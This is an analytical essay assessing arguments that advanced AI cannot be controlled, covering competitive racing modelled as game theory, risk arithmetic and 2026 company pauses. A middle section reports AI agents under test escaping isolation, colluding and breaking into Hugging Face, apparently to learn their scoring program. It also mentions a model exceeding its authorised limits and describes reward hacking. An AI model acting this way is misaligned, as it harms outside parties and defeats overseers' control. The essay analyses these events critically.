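He supports the list with a broader claim that no protective measure in history has lasted, citing picked locks, robbed bank vaults, hijacked aeroplanes and forged money. He calls this the Fundamental Theorem of Security and adds, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No observation could refute this, since a system that has held for a century may still fail tomorrow. His examples also show only that somebody has defeated each type of protection at least once, and most locked doors still stay shut every night.

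### Learning from small failures

Failures can also make a technology safer. McGregor reports that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry systematically studies its accidents and near misses. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly.

Yampolskiy replies that this won't work for superintelligence because people will have only one chance. Someone whose bank account is hacked gets a new password and card, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. In the 2016 paper he calls the safety of a superintelligence "a binary option", with no partial failures.

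This is hard to reconcile with his claim that damage is proportional to capability. If that is true and capability grows gradually, people should see failures that kill dozens and then thousands before one that could kill everyone. Lex Fridman made a similar objection on his podcast. He didn't think developers could leap from a system that helps people write emails to one that destroys civilisation, and he expected them to see new dangers coming and prepare defences.

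Yampolskiy answered that a model may be like a child, not yet very capable when developers test it but able to become much more dangerous as it learns from the real world. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that a model might become superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run and that its developers might not test it until the end. Developers can guard against such a surprise by testing copies of a model during training, but they would have to know what to look for.

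He also doubts that people would act on a warning. He compares AI accidents to vaccines, which make the body slightly ill and leave it better able to tolerate the disease. He thinks that if an accident killed 12 people, the public would notice that everyone else was still alive and carry on. Some accidents in other industries have drawn a stronger response. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, but only after a second crash.

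The claim that people will have only one chance depends largely on a sudden jump in capability, and Barrat's book is mainly about how such a jump might happen.

### Barrat's intelligence explosion

*The Intelligence Explosion* (Barrat, 2025) starts with the worst outcomes and then turns to present AI, in chapters with subtitles such as "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal", followed by three chapters on the intelligence explosion and one on alignment. Barrat summarises the argument in *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*. Chatbots invent facts, and he imagines one citing a study by a non-existent Stanford researcher who found that eating chocolate every day improves memory. As models grow, they also gain abilities that nobody programmed, such as translation. Barrat expects AI to become even less predictable as companies approach AGI, which he thinks could lead to an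 intelligence explosion.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an AI designs a more capable AI, which is better at designing the next one, until the result is far beyond human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. Barrat adds that people would probably lose control of the resulting AI, because its goals might differ from theirs.

Barrat supports this largely with the views of experts. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told him that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures, so anything more intelligent would steer it instead. According to Kirkus Reviews, one of Barrat's experts compares releasing open-source code to publishing plans for a nuclear bomb, and another imagines people having to destroy rogue data centres. Experts know a great deal about present models, but none has seen a superintelligence. Barrat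 also chose whom to quote, and Publishers Weekly's reviewer found few alternative perspectives in *The Intelligence Explosion*. His interviews therefore have the same weakness as Yampolskiy's list.

The errors of present chatbots are also weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. An AI would have to do excellent research to improve itself, and inventing studies would get in the way. If anything, Barrat's evidence that AI is unreliable is a reason to expect the explosion later. He also warns that an AI asked to eliminate cancer might eliminate people, because, he says, AI has never shown common sense. But an AI capable of killing everyone would surely understand that patients want to survive their treatment. The real danger is that it might understand the request and still pursue some other goal it had picked up in training. The bicycle program is a better example of this than the chocolate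 study.

An essay in the online magazine Persuasion rejects the explosion altogether. Its author points out that computers have translated and improved programs for decades, and argues that nearly every real process reaches a point where no further improvement is possible. Whether AI would reach that point early depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds 80 per cent as much as the previous one. The total gain can never exceed

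10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points.

If each round instead adds 10 per cent more than the one before, the total after 20 rounds is about 573 points and grows faster with each round. The essay gives no reason to think that AI research resembles the first case more than the second. Yampolskiy also told Fridman that even if there is a limit, it may be far above human ability.

Companies have started to build part of the loop in which AI improves AI, but each round still depends on people. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour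 tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

### Safety that has to last for ever

Yampolskiy told Fridman that controlling a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The software would have to work on the first try and have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while learning, modifying itself and dealing with malicious people. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said his estimate of a more than 99 per cent chance of extinction is just a way of expressing this impossibility.

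The comparison to perpetual motion machines is misleading. Physicists reject those machines because they would break well-tested laws about energy, and no similar law implies that software must eventually cause a disaster. A system with bugs can also be safe. Airliners fly with imperfect software, and pilots and backup systems handle most of the faults.

But Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up over time. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a disaster in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if there was none in the first, and so on. The chance of a disaster within *n* years is

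1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If the chance is 1 per cent every year, the total over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Over a thousand years it is more than 99.99 per cent. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total levels off just under 2 per cent.

The result depends on how the yearly risk changes. Yampolskiy expects it to rise as AI becomes more capable. If it doubled every year from 1 per cent, the total would reach 82 per cent after seven years. People who expect engineers to learn from failures think the yearly risk will fall, but it would have to fall quickly to keep the total low. The death rate in aviation fell 81-fold in about fifty years, which means it halved roughly every eight years. If the yearly risk from AI started at 1 per cent and fell at that speed, the total over a century would be about 11 per cent. That is far from certain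 doom, but most people would consider it much too high if the disaster is human extinction.

A list of accidents can't show which of these paths AI is on, because that requires accident rates over time. Aviation improved by studying past crashes. No one could study an AI disaster that left no survivors, so studying smaller failures would reduce the risk of one only if they had similar causes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

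In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

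On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said the incident showed his predictions were "spot on", because he had written in 2012 that AI would escape from any confinement. He spoke of thousands of agents working together for months, although METR counted about 1,200 and the attack itself took three days. A prediction that AI will escape some day can't be proven wrong, so one escape does little to confirm it.

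The details of the incident support Yampolskiy better than the prediction does. He argued in the same interview that testing has become dangerous, since a system may escape before its developers decide whether to release it. These agents did escape during a test, and another company disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to the agents. Yampolskiy also asked what else AI systems might have done that nobody has noticed, which is a fair question because a list of known accidents leaves out any that an AI has successfully hidden.

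The incident also has the same pattern as the bicycle program. The agents were trying to earn a score, and many of them sought information about the scoring in a way nobody had intended. The incident gives less support to the prediction Barrat made in 2013. In a clip played on WXXI's *Connections with Evan Dawson*, he said that intelligent machines would develop drives of their own, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. METR's explanation of the attack involves neither drive, though Barrat could reply that access to another company's computers is a resource.

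Yampolskiy thinks the agents cooperated easily because they were copies of one model. If so, their failures were not independent, and adding more copies to watch the others might not have helped. But about 500 agents did not join the attack, so copies of a model can behave differently when they receive different inputs.

People regained control. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened from the messages. This looks like a bounded loss of control in the classification that Uuk and colleagues report. The incident shows that present agents can get past safeguards that their developers relied on, and it is a much better warning about advanced AI than an invented study about chocolate. But it doesn't show whether people could contain a more capable system.

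The reaction also tests the vaccine comparison. Yampolskiy said he would have expected the incident to scare people out of building anything more capable, and he was annoyed that it hadn't. But he saw it as a positive sign that at least two leading companies had paused some of their work for a couple of weeks.

He also complained that companies release even models that fail every safety test. Four weeks later, Reuters published *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The report supports Yampolskiy's view that developers still can't make their newest models behave reliably, but it also counters his complaint, because OpenAI found the problem and held the model back. Cancelling a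 release doesn't address harm that a model causes during testing, as the agents did in July.

Unlike lists of accidents, some of the evidence from 2026 shows how often failures occur relative to use. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the true rate of misbehaviour also halved, the expected harm may not have, because it equals the number of failures multiplied by the average damage each one causes. If a new model fails half as often but does three times as much damage when it fails, the same amount of use produces 50 per cent more harm.

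## How competition could defeat control even if it is technically possible

In *Driven to Extinction*, Axiom argues that companies and governments in a race would leave out even safeguards that worked. This part of his case depends on developers' incentives rather than theorems about computers, so a technical breakthrough would not refute it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Axiom's first chapter contains an argument of this form:

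1. Safety measures make AI less capable, or slower and more expensive to develop.
2. Developers who skip these measures will beat developers who keep them.
3. No authority can make every developer keep them.
4. One uncontrolled AGI is enough for a catastrophe.
5. So somebody will build an uncontrolled AGI, even if a controllable one is possible.

The author, then writing as A. Nobody, stated the fourth premise most clearly when he defended his original essay against a critique that a reader had asked ChatGPT to write. The critique objected that countries might cooperate. He replied that he expected some but not complete cooperation, and that for a hostile AGI "just one would do it".

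The argument from competition depends heavily on how many developers there are, because small chances of cheating add up across them. If ten developers can build AGI and each has a 5 per cent chance of dropping its safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With a hundred developers, it is more than 99 per cent.

The first premise is true of some safety measures. Months of testing delay a release, and filters sometimes block harmless requests. But customers also want control. A firm that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers wants it to do only that. Axiom writes that no military wants an AI its enemies can easily disable, and that no corporation wants one that "passively accepts shutdown". This confuses owners with enemies, since a general who wants his drones to ignore the enemy's signals still has every reason to want them to obey his own. Competition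 is more likely to make firms drop measures that customers never notice, such as checking whether a model behaves well only during tests.

Axiom supports the second premise with examples from finance, pharmaceuticals and environmental policy, where companies exploit loopholes and lobby for weaker rules. They do, but drug companies also spend years on clinical trials. A company that skipped them wouldn't beat its rivals, because regulators wouldn't let it sell the drug. So whether reckless developers win depends on whether anyone can enforce the rules, which is the third premise.

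The fourth premise assumes that nobody could stop the one uncontrolled system. If most developers had controllable AI that was at least as capable, they might use it to find and contain that system. Axiom dismisses the use of AI to police AI, comparing it to asking a politician to watch himself for corruption. That comparison works only if the policing AI is itself uncontrolled, but this argument is supposed to hold even if control is possible. He would do better to argue that attack may be easier than defence, or that the reckless developer may be ahead.

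### Competition and technical impossibility

Axiom also claims that alignment is technically impossible, for a separate reason. He expects an AGI that can rewrite its own code to rewrite its goals to become more efficient. One commenter asked what the efficiency would be for, and pointed out that a goal-driven system has a motive to keep its goal, since changing it would make the original goal harder to achieve. A. Nobody answered that he meant efficiency at the task the AI had been given. But then the AI keeps its task, and he has not explained why its goal would drift. The separate problem of an AI carrying out a badly worded task in a disastrous way might still arise.

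The two claims also call for different remedies. If control is technically impossible, the only safe policy is not to build AGI, but if competition is the obstacle, people could remove it by changing developers' incentives. Axiom partly concedes this when he writes that alignment research and summits are misdirected "unless they also address the competitive incentives", even though he criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving room for an "unless".

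### Two developers in a race

Axiom calls the race a textbook case of game theory, in which each side must act in its own interest even though the result is disastrous for all. Whether that is right depends on the payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out a simple model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. The model's players are countries, but it works equally well for companies. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

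Suppose only two companies, Alder and Birch, can build AGI. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep its safety measures ("restrain") or drop them ("race"). The first to build AGI gains 100 and the second gains 20. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects to gain 60. If only one races, it comes first nine times out of ten and expects

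0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92,

while the other expects 28.

Racing also creates a probability *p* of a disaster that would lower each company's payoff by 400. In this model, *p* is the same whether one company races or both do. If *p* is 5 per cent, any racing lowers each company's expected payoff by 20. In each cell of the table, Alder's payoff comes first.

| Chance of disaster: 5% | Birch restrains | Birch races |
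|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 60, 60 | 8, 72 |
| Alder races | 72, 8 | 40, 40 |

If Birch restrains, Alder gets 72 by racing and 60 by restraining. If Birch races, Alder gets 40 by racing and 8 by restraining. Alder does better by racing whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both race and get 40 each, although each would get 60 if both restrained. The situation Axiom describes is a prisoner's dilemma like this one.

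Now suppose both companies think the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. Any racing then costs each of them 40.

| Chance of disaster: 10% | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 60, 60 | −12, 52 |
| Alder races | 52, −12 | 20, 20 |

If Birch restrains, Alder now does better by restraining too, since 60 is more than 52. If Birch races, Alder still does better by racing. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it can count on the other to do the same. Both companies could still end up racing, but only because they don't trust each other.

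To find where one game turns into the other, let *A* be the prize for coming first, *B* the prize for coming second, *x* the chance that a company comes first when only its rival races, and *D* the loss from a disaster. Racing against a restrained rival pays if

(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *pD*.

With these numbers the left side is 0.4 × 80 = 32, so the game changes when *p* exceeds 32/400, or 8 per cent. If the disaster cost 4,000 instead of 400, the threshold would be 0.8 per cent. Abraham and colleagues' condition is the same, except that it has a single cost in place of *pD*.

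Axiom writes that the market would compel chief executives to keep building even if they all acknowledged the danger. But a chief executive who really believed that racing would kill everyone, including her shareholders, would gain nothing by racing alone. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma less as disaster becomes more certain. Axiom's conclusion therefore holds only if developers underestimate the risk or are convinced that somebody else will race anyway.

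Such developers may well exist. Suppose Alder puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and Birch puts it at 2 per cent. Birch will race whatever Alder does. Alder then expects a payoff of −52 if it holds back and −20 if it races, so one optimistic developer is enough to make both race, despite Alder's fears.

Alder's choice also depends on how much it trusts Birch. If both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, Alder should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that Birch will too. If they put it at 20 per cent, Alder needs to be only 40 per cent sure, so the more they fear a disaster, the less trust Alder needs to hold back.

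Alder races against a racing rival partly because, in the model, a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to, say, 25, Alder's expected payoff would be −40 if it joined the race and −12 if it stayed out. Alder would then hold back whether or not Birch raced.

Real developers also make the choice repeatedly, so if one cheats, its rival can punish it by racing from then on. Abraham and colleagues show that this threat can sustain restraint if AGI seems far enough away and both sides earn more in the meantime by restraining than by racing. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, developers can expect about nine more years without it, so they have a lot to lose by cheating. If the chance is 50 per cent, they can expect only one more year. Restraint therefore gets harder to maintain as developers come to believe that AGI is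 close.

### Changing the payoffs

Governments could change these incentives by punishing developers who race. At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, Alder gains 12 by racing alone, so an expected penalty of more than 12 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If inspectors caught only half of the developers who raced, the actual penalty would have to exceed 24. An expected penalty above 32 would make restraint the better choice even if the rival raced.

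Axiom says a global treaty is the only meaningful solution, but he doesn't expect one. He calls the necessary coordination "effectively impossible" because every state would suspect the others of continuing development in secret. Critics reply that countries have cooperated before, for example to protect the ozone layer and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A. Nobody answered that industry had an alternative to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas AGI has no substitute. He also said that everyone wants the advantage AGI would bring, while nobody wants a nuclear war.

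His answer about ozone is good. His answer about nuclear weapons is weaker, because they also give a state an advantage, and most states that could have built them chose not to. But a few did build them, and if one defector is enough for catastrophe, a treaty with that record would fail. The Biological Weapons Convention, which Abraham and colleagues give as an example of collective restraint, supports Axiom more than it supports his critics. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspections that might have exposed it.

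*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter-productive*, a forum post, objects that people who call such laws impossible are usually not lawyers and tend to think only of the United States. It points to AI laws in the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and argues that companies care about class actions and real punishment. Axiom's general answer is that companies will find loopholes. Even a well-drafted liability law has limits, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody can sue after human extinction. But companies that fear lawsuits over smaller accidents may adopt precautions that also make large ones less likely.

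To enforce any of these rules, regulators would have to find out who is breaking them. Inspectors could monitor the data centres and specialised chips that developers use to train the largest models. Axiom replies that AGI needs no uranium or centrifuges, only knowledge, code and computing power, which he expects to become cheap enough for independent groups. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, a billion-dollar project would cost about a million dollars after ten years. Inspections may therefore work for a limited time. Inspectors would also find it easier to measure how much computing a developer was doing than to tell whether it had skipped its safety tests.

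Still, developers could use a delay to make safety measures cheaper or to build defences. Axiom's reply to such proposals is that "someone will always break ranks", as A. Nobody put it in the comments on his essay. That may be true, but it is a prediction about people's behaviour, and the payoffs don't guarantee it.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) seemed to confirm Axiom's argument. Earlier versions required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. On 24 February, version 3.0 dropped this commitment, which is quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy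 pledge*. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

That is very close to Axiom's second and third premises, and it comes from a company that had presented itself as unusually cautious. But Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, whose authors at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's measures if they were more effective and it could adopt them at similar cost.

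The company's explanation fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, because it implies that Anthropic would restrain itself if others did. But outsiders should be careful about accepting this. A company that intended to race anyway would have good reason to say the same thing, since it would gain if its rivals slowed down.

On July 28, 1,134 employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. To help with the trust problem, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI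 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axiom says the same, but he expects competitors to reject any agreement to stop, whereas senior people at rival companies signed this letter asking for the means to reach one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. However, signing required little sacrifice, and the letter committed none of the signatories' employers to anything.

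The pauses that followed were more disruptive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

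These decisions count against Axiom's claim that competitors have never put safety before victory. Neither company waited for a treaty, and both gave up time that a rival could use. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. But the pauses were partial, the August ones lasted only weeks, and all of them came after something had gone wrong. The companies may have been protecting themselves from lawsuits and lost customers. If so, the pauses still weaken Axiom's second premise, because they suggest that recklessness can hurt a developer more than it helps.

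In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Players might get out of an assurance game this way, with one moving first and the other following. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and neither company promised to slow down on its own. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. If he acts on that view, his optimism could make a more worried rival race too, as Birch's does.

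On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported, so it does little to change the payoffs directly. Audits could still make a difference if rivals learned the results, because Alder's choice depends on how sure it is about Birch. But the accord covers only six American companies, and Axiom's argument requires only that one developer anywhere refuse.

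## Acting without proof: uncertainty, precaution and the burden of proof

The theorems and the failures so far don't settle whether people will be able to control advanced AI, but governments and companies have to decide what to build in the meantime. McKee thinks the uncertainty is a reason to prepare now. Yampolskiy thinks nobody should build advanced AI until someone proves that people can control it.

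### McKee's argument

McKee's argument in *Uncontrollable* has four premises:

1. AI is becoming more capable very quickly.
2. People may fail to align advanced AI with what they want.
3. People may also be unable to stop an AI that they have failed to align.
4. The resulting harm could be as great as human extinction.

McKee concludes that people should act now, even though nobody knows whether or when these dangers will arise. In a 2023 interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined*, he explained that misalignment, the inability to stop an AI and rapid progress are dangerous mainly in combination. It would matter much less whether anyone could stop an aligned AI, and misalignment would do less damage if operators could stop the system. Slower progress would give people more time to work on both problems.

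A reader can therefore doubt every premise and still find the total risk alarming. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI far more capable than people arrives within thirty years. If it arrives, there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment fails. If alignment fails, there is a 50 per cent chance that control fails too, and if both fail, a 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out. The chance of extinction is then

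0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1,

or 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Halving all four reduces it to about 0.6 per cent.

McKee doesn't claim to know the right figures. He told Greenberg that everyone is "kind of guessing" about advanced AI, because nothing like it has happened before. He estimates when it might arrive using surveys of experts, statements by leading researchers and an online forecasting site, none of which he considers definitive.

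He also argues that nobody can use this uncertainty to stay neutral, because people who decline to take a side in practice support those who think nothing needs to be done. Greenberg replied that people with limited time reasonably leave most problems alone, and McKee accepted this. His argument shows that doing nothing is a choice, but not that it is the wrong one. For example, most people do nothing about asteroids, and they are probably right.

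So McKee needs a reason to think that acting too late would be worse than acting too early. He points out that societies often take ten or twenty years to organise a response to a problem, so they may need to start now even if superintelligence is twenty years away. As an example of how little warning people can get, he notes that *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, published in late 2019, did not mention a pandemic.

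McKee's book opens by recalling confident scepticism about nuclear power that soon proved wrong, according to The SGEM (2026), a podcast on emergency medicine. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first reactor ran nine years later. But it is easy to find examples of both failed scepticism and failed enthusiasm. In 1954 the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear electricity to become too cheap to meter.

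McKee also compares the present to a "smoke detector" moment. People leave a building when the alarm goes off, although the cause is usually burnt toast, because leaving takes only a few minutes and staying could be fatal. The same reasoning supports precautions against AI that require small sacrifices, even if disaster is unlikely. It gives much less support to precautions that require large ones, such as giving up a technology that might cure diseases.

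### Cookies, cupboards and a four-year-old

McKee told Greenberg that he avoided jargon, tried out examples on people who didn't follow the subject, and ended each chapter with its key messages. He illustrates what intelligence can do by pointing out that no other species bakes cookies. He compares reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward without doing the job, to tidying up before a party by stuffing things into a cupboard. He uses four people ordering a pizza to introduce the problem of whose values an AI should follow.

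McKee also compares a superintelligence to the reader as an adult, and humanity to the reader at the age of four. The child could not have imagined what the adult would be able to do. This illustrates a gap in ability well, but the adult usually still wants to be healthy, loved and alive, as the child did. A reader could accept the comparison and conclude that a superintelligence will look after us, so McKee needs a separate argument that its goals might differ from ours.

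### Asimov's laws and the robot surgeon

McKee begins that argument with a chapter on the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for his stories in the 1940s. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. McKee uses the laws to show that simple rules don't work. For example, he asks whether a robot bound by the First Law could perform surgery, since it would have to cut into a patient to remove a tumour.

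In *Uncontrollable* (2025), a generally favourable review on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey objects that current models already have enough common sense to answer this question wisely. A few years earlier, he had worried that developers would have to program something like Asimov's laws into AI before it could understand them. By January 2025 he thought that models understood such laws better than 90 per cent of people and that developers could still at least partly change the models' goals.

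McCluskey is right about the surgeon but, as he recognises, a model can understand a rule without following it. He is unsure how thoroughly developers can turn a system trained to predict text into one that obeys such laws, and he asks whether companies will care enough to resolve conflicts between the laws and everything else they train a model to do. Events since his review support this doubt. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, even though it could almost certainly have explained what an authorised limit is.

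McCluskey is more worried about the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction. An AI that took the law seriously would redirect most of the money people spend on things like beer, skiing and fancy churches to curing cancer and depression. He talked Anthropic's Claude into agreeing that rich countries would have to devote well over 90 per cent of their income to reducing harm, though he wondered whether it was just telling him what he wanted to hear. The AI would also postpone obeying people until it had prevented all avoidable harm. He thinks people might live long enough to see that happen, but might not enjoy life much in the meantime.

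McCluskey's example supports McKee's argument better than the surgeon example does, because common sense doesn't solve the problem. The surgeon's robot only has to understand what the law is for, but in McCluskey's example, an AI that understands harm better will find more of it to prevent. McCluskey suggests ranking obedience above the prevention of harm. The AI would then stop when told to, but it would also obey malicious orders.

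McKee calls Asimov's laws "not even remotely viable". McCluskey thinks they are close enough to viable that people will be tempted to use them or something similar. If McCluskey is right, developers may adopt rules whose effects they haven't thought through, which would make McKee's chapter more useful.

### How bad, and how soon

McCluskey also objects that McKee doesn't quite explain why misalignment would lead to extinction. From McKee's analysis alone, he would expect a large risk of a safe but mediocre life, like that of the pampered humans in the film *WALL-E*, and he would wonder why so many experts were talking about extinction. He mostly excuses the gap because the subject is difficult and few near-term decisions depend on whether AI would treat people like pets or the way humans treated the Neanderthals.

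That excuse works for modest policies such as funding safety research, which a government has good reason to do in either case. But the difference matters a great deal for a ban, because people might accept some risk of a dull future in return for cures for cancer, while few would accept the same risk of extinction. McKee's fourth premise therefore needs more support than McCluskey asks for.

McKee had partly explained his approach a year earlier. He told Greenberg that a more detailed story of disaster is easier to imagine but less likely to come true, since more things have to happen as described. He compared the situation to playing the best chess program, where he knows he will lose but not how. But the chess program's goal is to beat him, so to apply the comparison to extinction, he has to show that an AI would have a goal it couldn't achieve if people survived.

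McKee could also argue for a risk of extinction without that step. In an interview with Writers N Authors, he said AI could cause harm by accident, through misuse, or by seeking power for itself, and he mentioned the development of biological weapons. A murderous group could use an obedient AI to try to cause a pandemic, without any misalignment. But this risk would call for secure models and controls on laboratories, and better alignment with the user would not remove it.

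McCluskey also notes that McKee defines superintelligence weakly, first as something "more intelligent than most of us" and later as something that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human expert. Yet McKee clearly means a system that might be powerful enough to destroy the world. A system cleverer than most people might arrive soon and be easy for a team of specialists to control, while one that could defeat every government might take much longer. If McKee based his timeline on the weaker definition and his account of the danger on the stronger one, the threat would seem closer than his evidence shows.

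McKee's dates also vary. He predicts superintelligence in ten years at the start of the book, but later allows for ten to thirty, which is between 2033 and 2053 counting from publication. McCluskey doesn't mind the inconsistency, because experts disagree by about as much. He observes that leading AI companies had since become more confident of reaching superintelligence within five years, and asks whether they know more than other experts or whether optimists are more likely to run AI companies.

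### Handing over control willingly

McKee expects people to give up much of their control because AI is useful. He asks readers how much control they have over their phones. You choose your phone, but you can't easily live without one, refuse the user agreements or keep it off the internet. He thinks the same thing will happen with AI, as people build it into offices, hospitals and armies.

Greenberg asked why people couldn't just switch off an AI that misbehaved. McKee pointed to the internet, which has no off switch. He said that shutting it down would halt commerce and disrupt hospitals, that countries would have to agree on when to do it, and that an off switch would be an ideal target for terrorists. Greenberg replied that the internet isn't an agent and can't try to outwit anyone, while an AI might. McKee agreed and said this made AI more worrying.

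McKee's comparison with the internet also doesn't show that operators will lose control of each AI system. A company can shut down its own website in seconds, even though nobody can switch off the whole internet. Switching off one AI agent is similarly easy if it runs on its owner's computers and hasn't copied itself elsewhere. The comparison does fit a society that depends on AI in general.

Bayesian Investor adds two reasons why people might hand over control to AI. First, an army that waits for human approval may react too slowly to fight a more automated one. Second, some people have little to lose. For someone with two years to live, a 1 per cent chance of AI adding 300 years to her life would be worth three years on average, which is more than she has left. She might sensibly accept a risk that would be terrible for her grandchildren.

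McCluskey finds McKee's analysis of these temptations inconclusive but more than enough to create "a presumption of danger". If people have good reason to presume that advanced AI is dangerous, the burden of proof falls on its developers, who should have to show that it is safe before they build it.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy's demand for proof is much stricter than McKee's call for prudence. He makes claims about both who has to provide evidence and how much.

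The first claim has a lot of support. When there is too little evidence to show that AI is either safe or dangerous, developers can build it only if the burden of proof is on their critics. Developers know more about their systems, earn the profits and impose the risk on others, so it seems fair that they should have to prove safety. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risks from AI, would require companies to demonstrate safety by verifiable criteria before they develop critical systems, and compares this with normal practice in other high-risk industries.

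Those industries do place the burden on the developer, but none of them has to provide certainty. For airliners, American and European regulators require that any failure which would destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion per hour of flight. They based the figure on experience. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from faults in their systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible faults of this kind, so they allowed each of them

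(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

Drug companies have to show in controlled trials that a medicine works. Regulators approve it if its benefits outweigh its known risks, so they approve some chemotherapy drugs even though these kill some patients. Trials miss rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring a drug after approval and can withdraw it.

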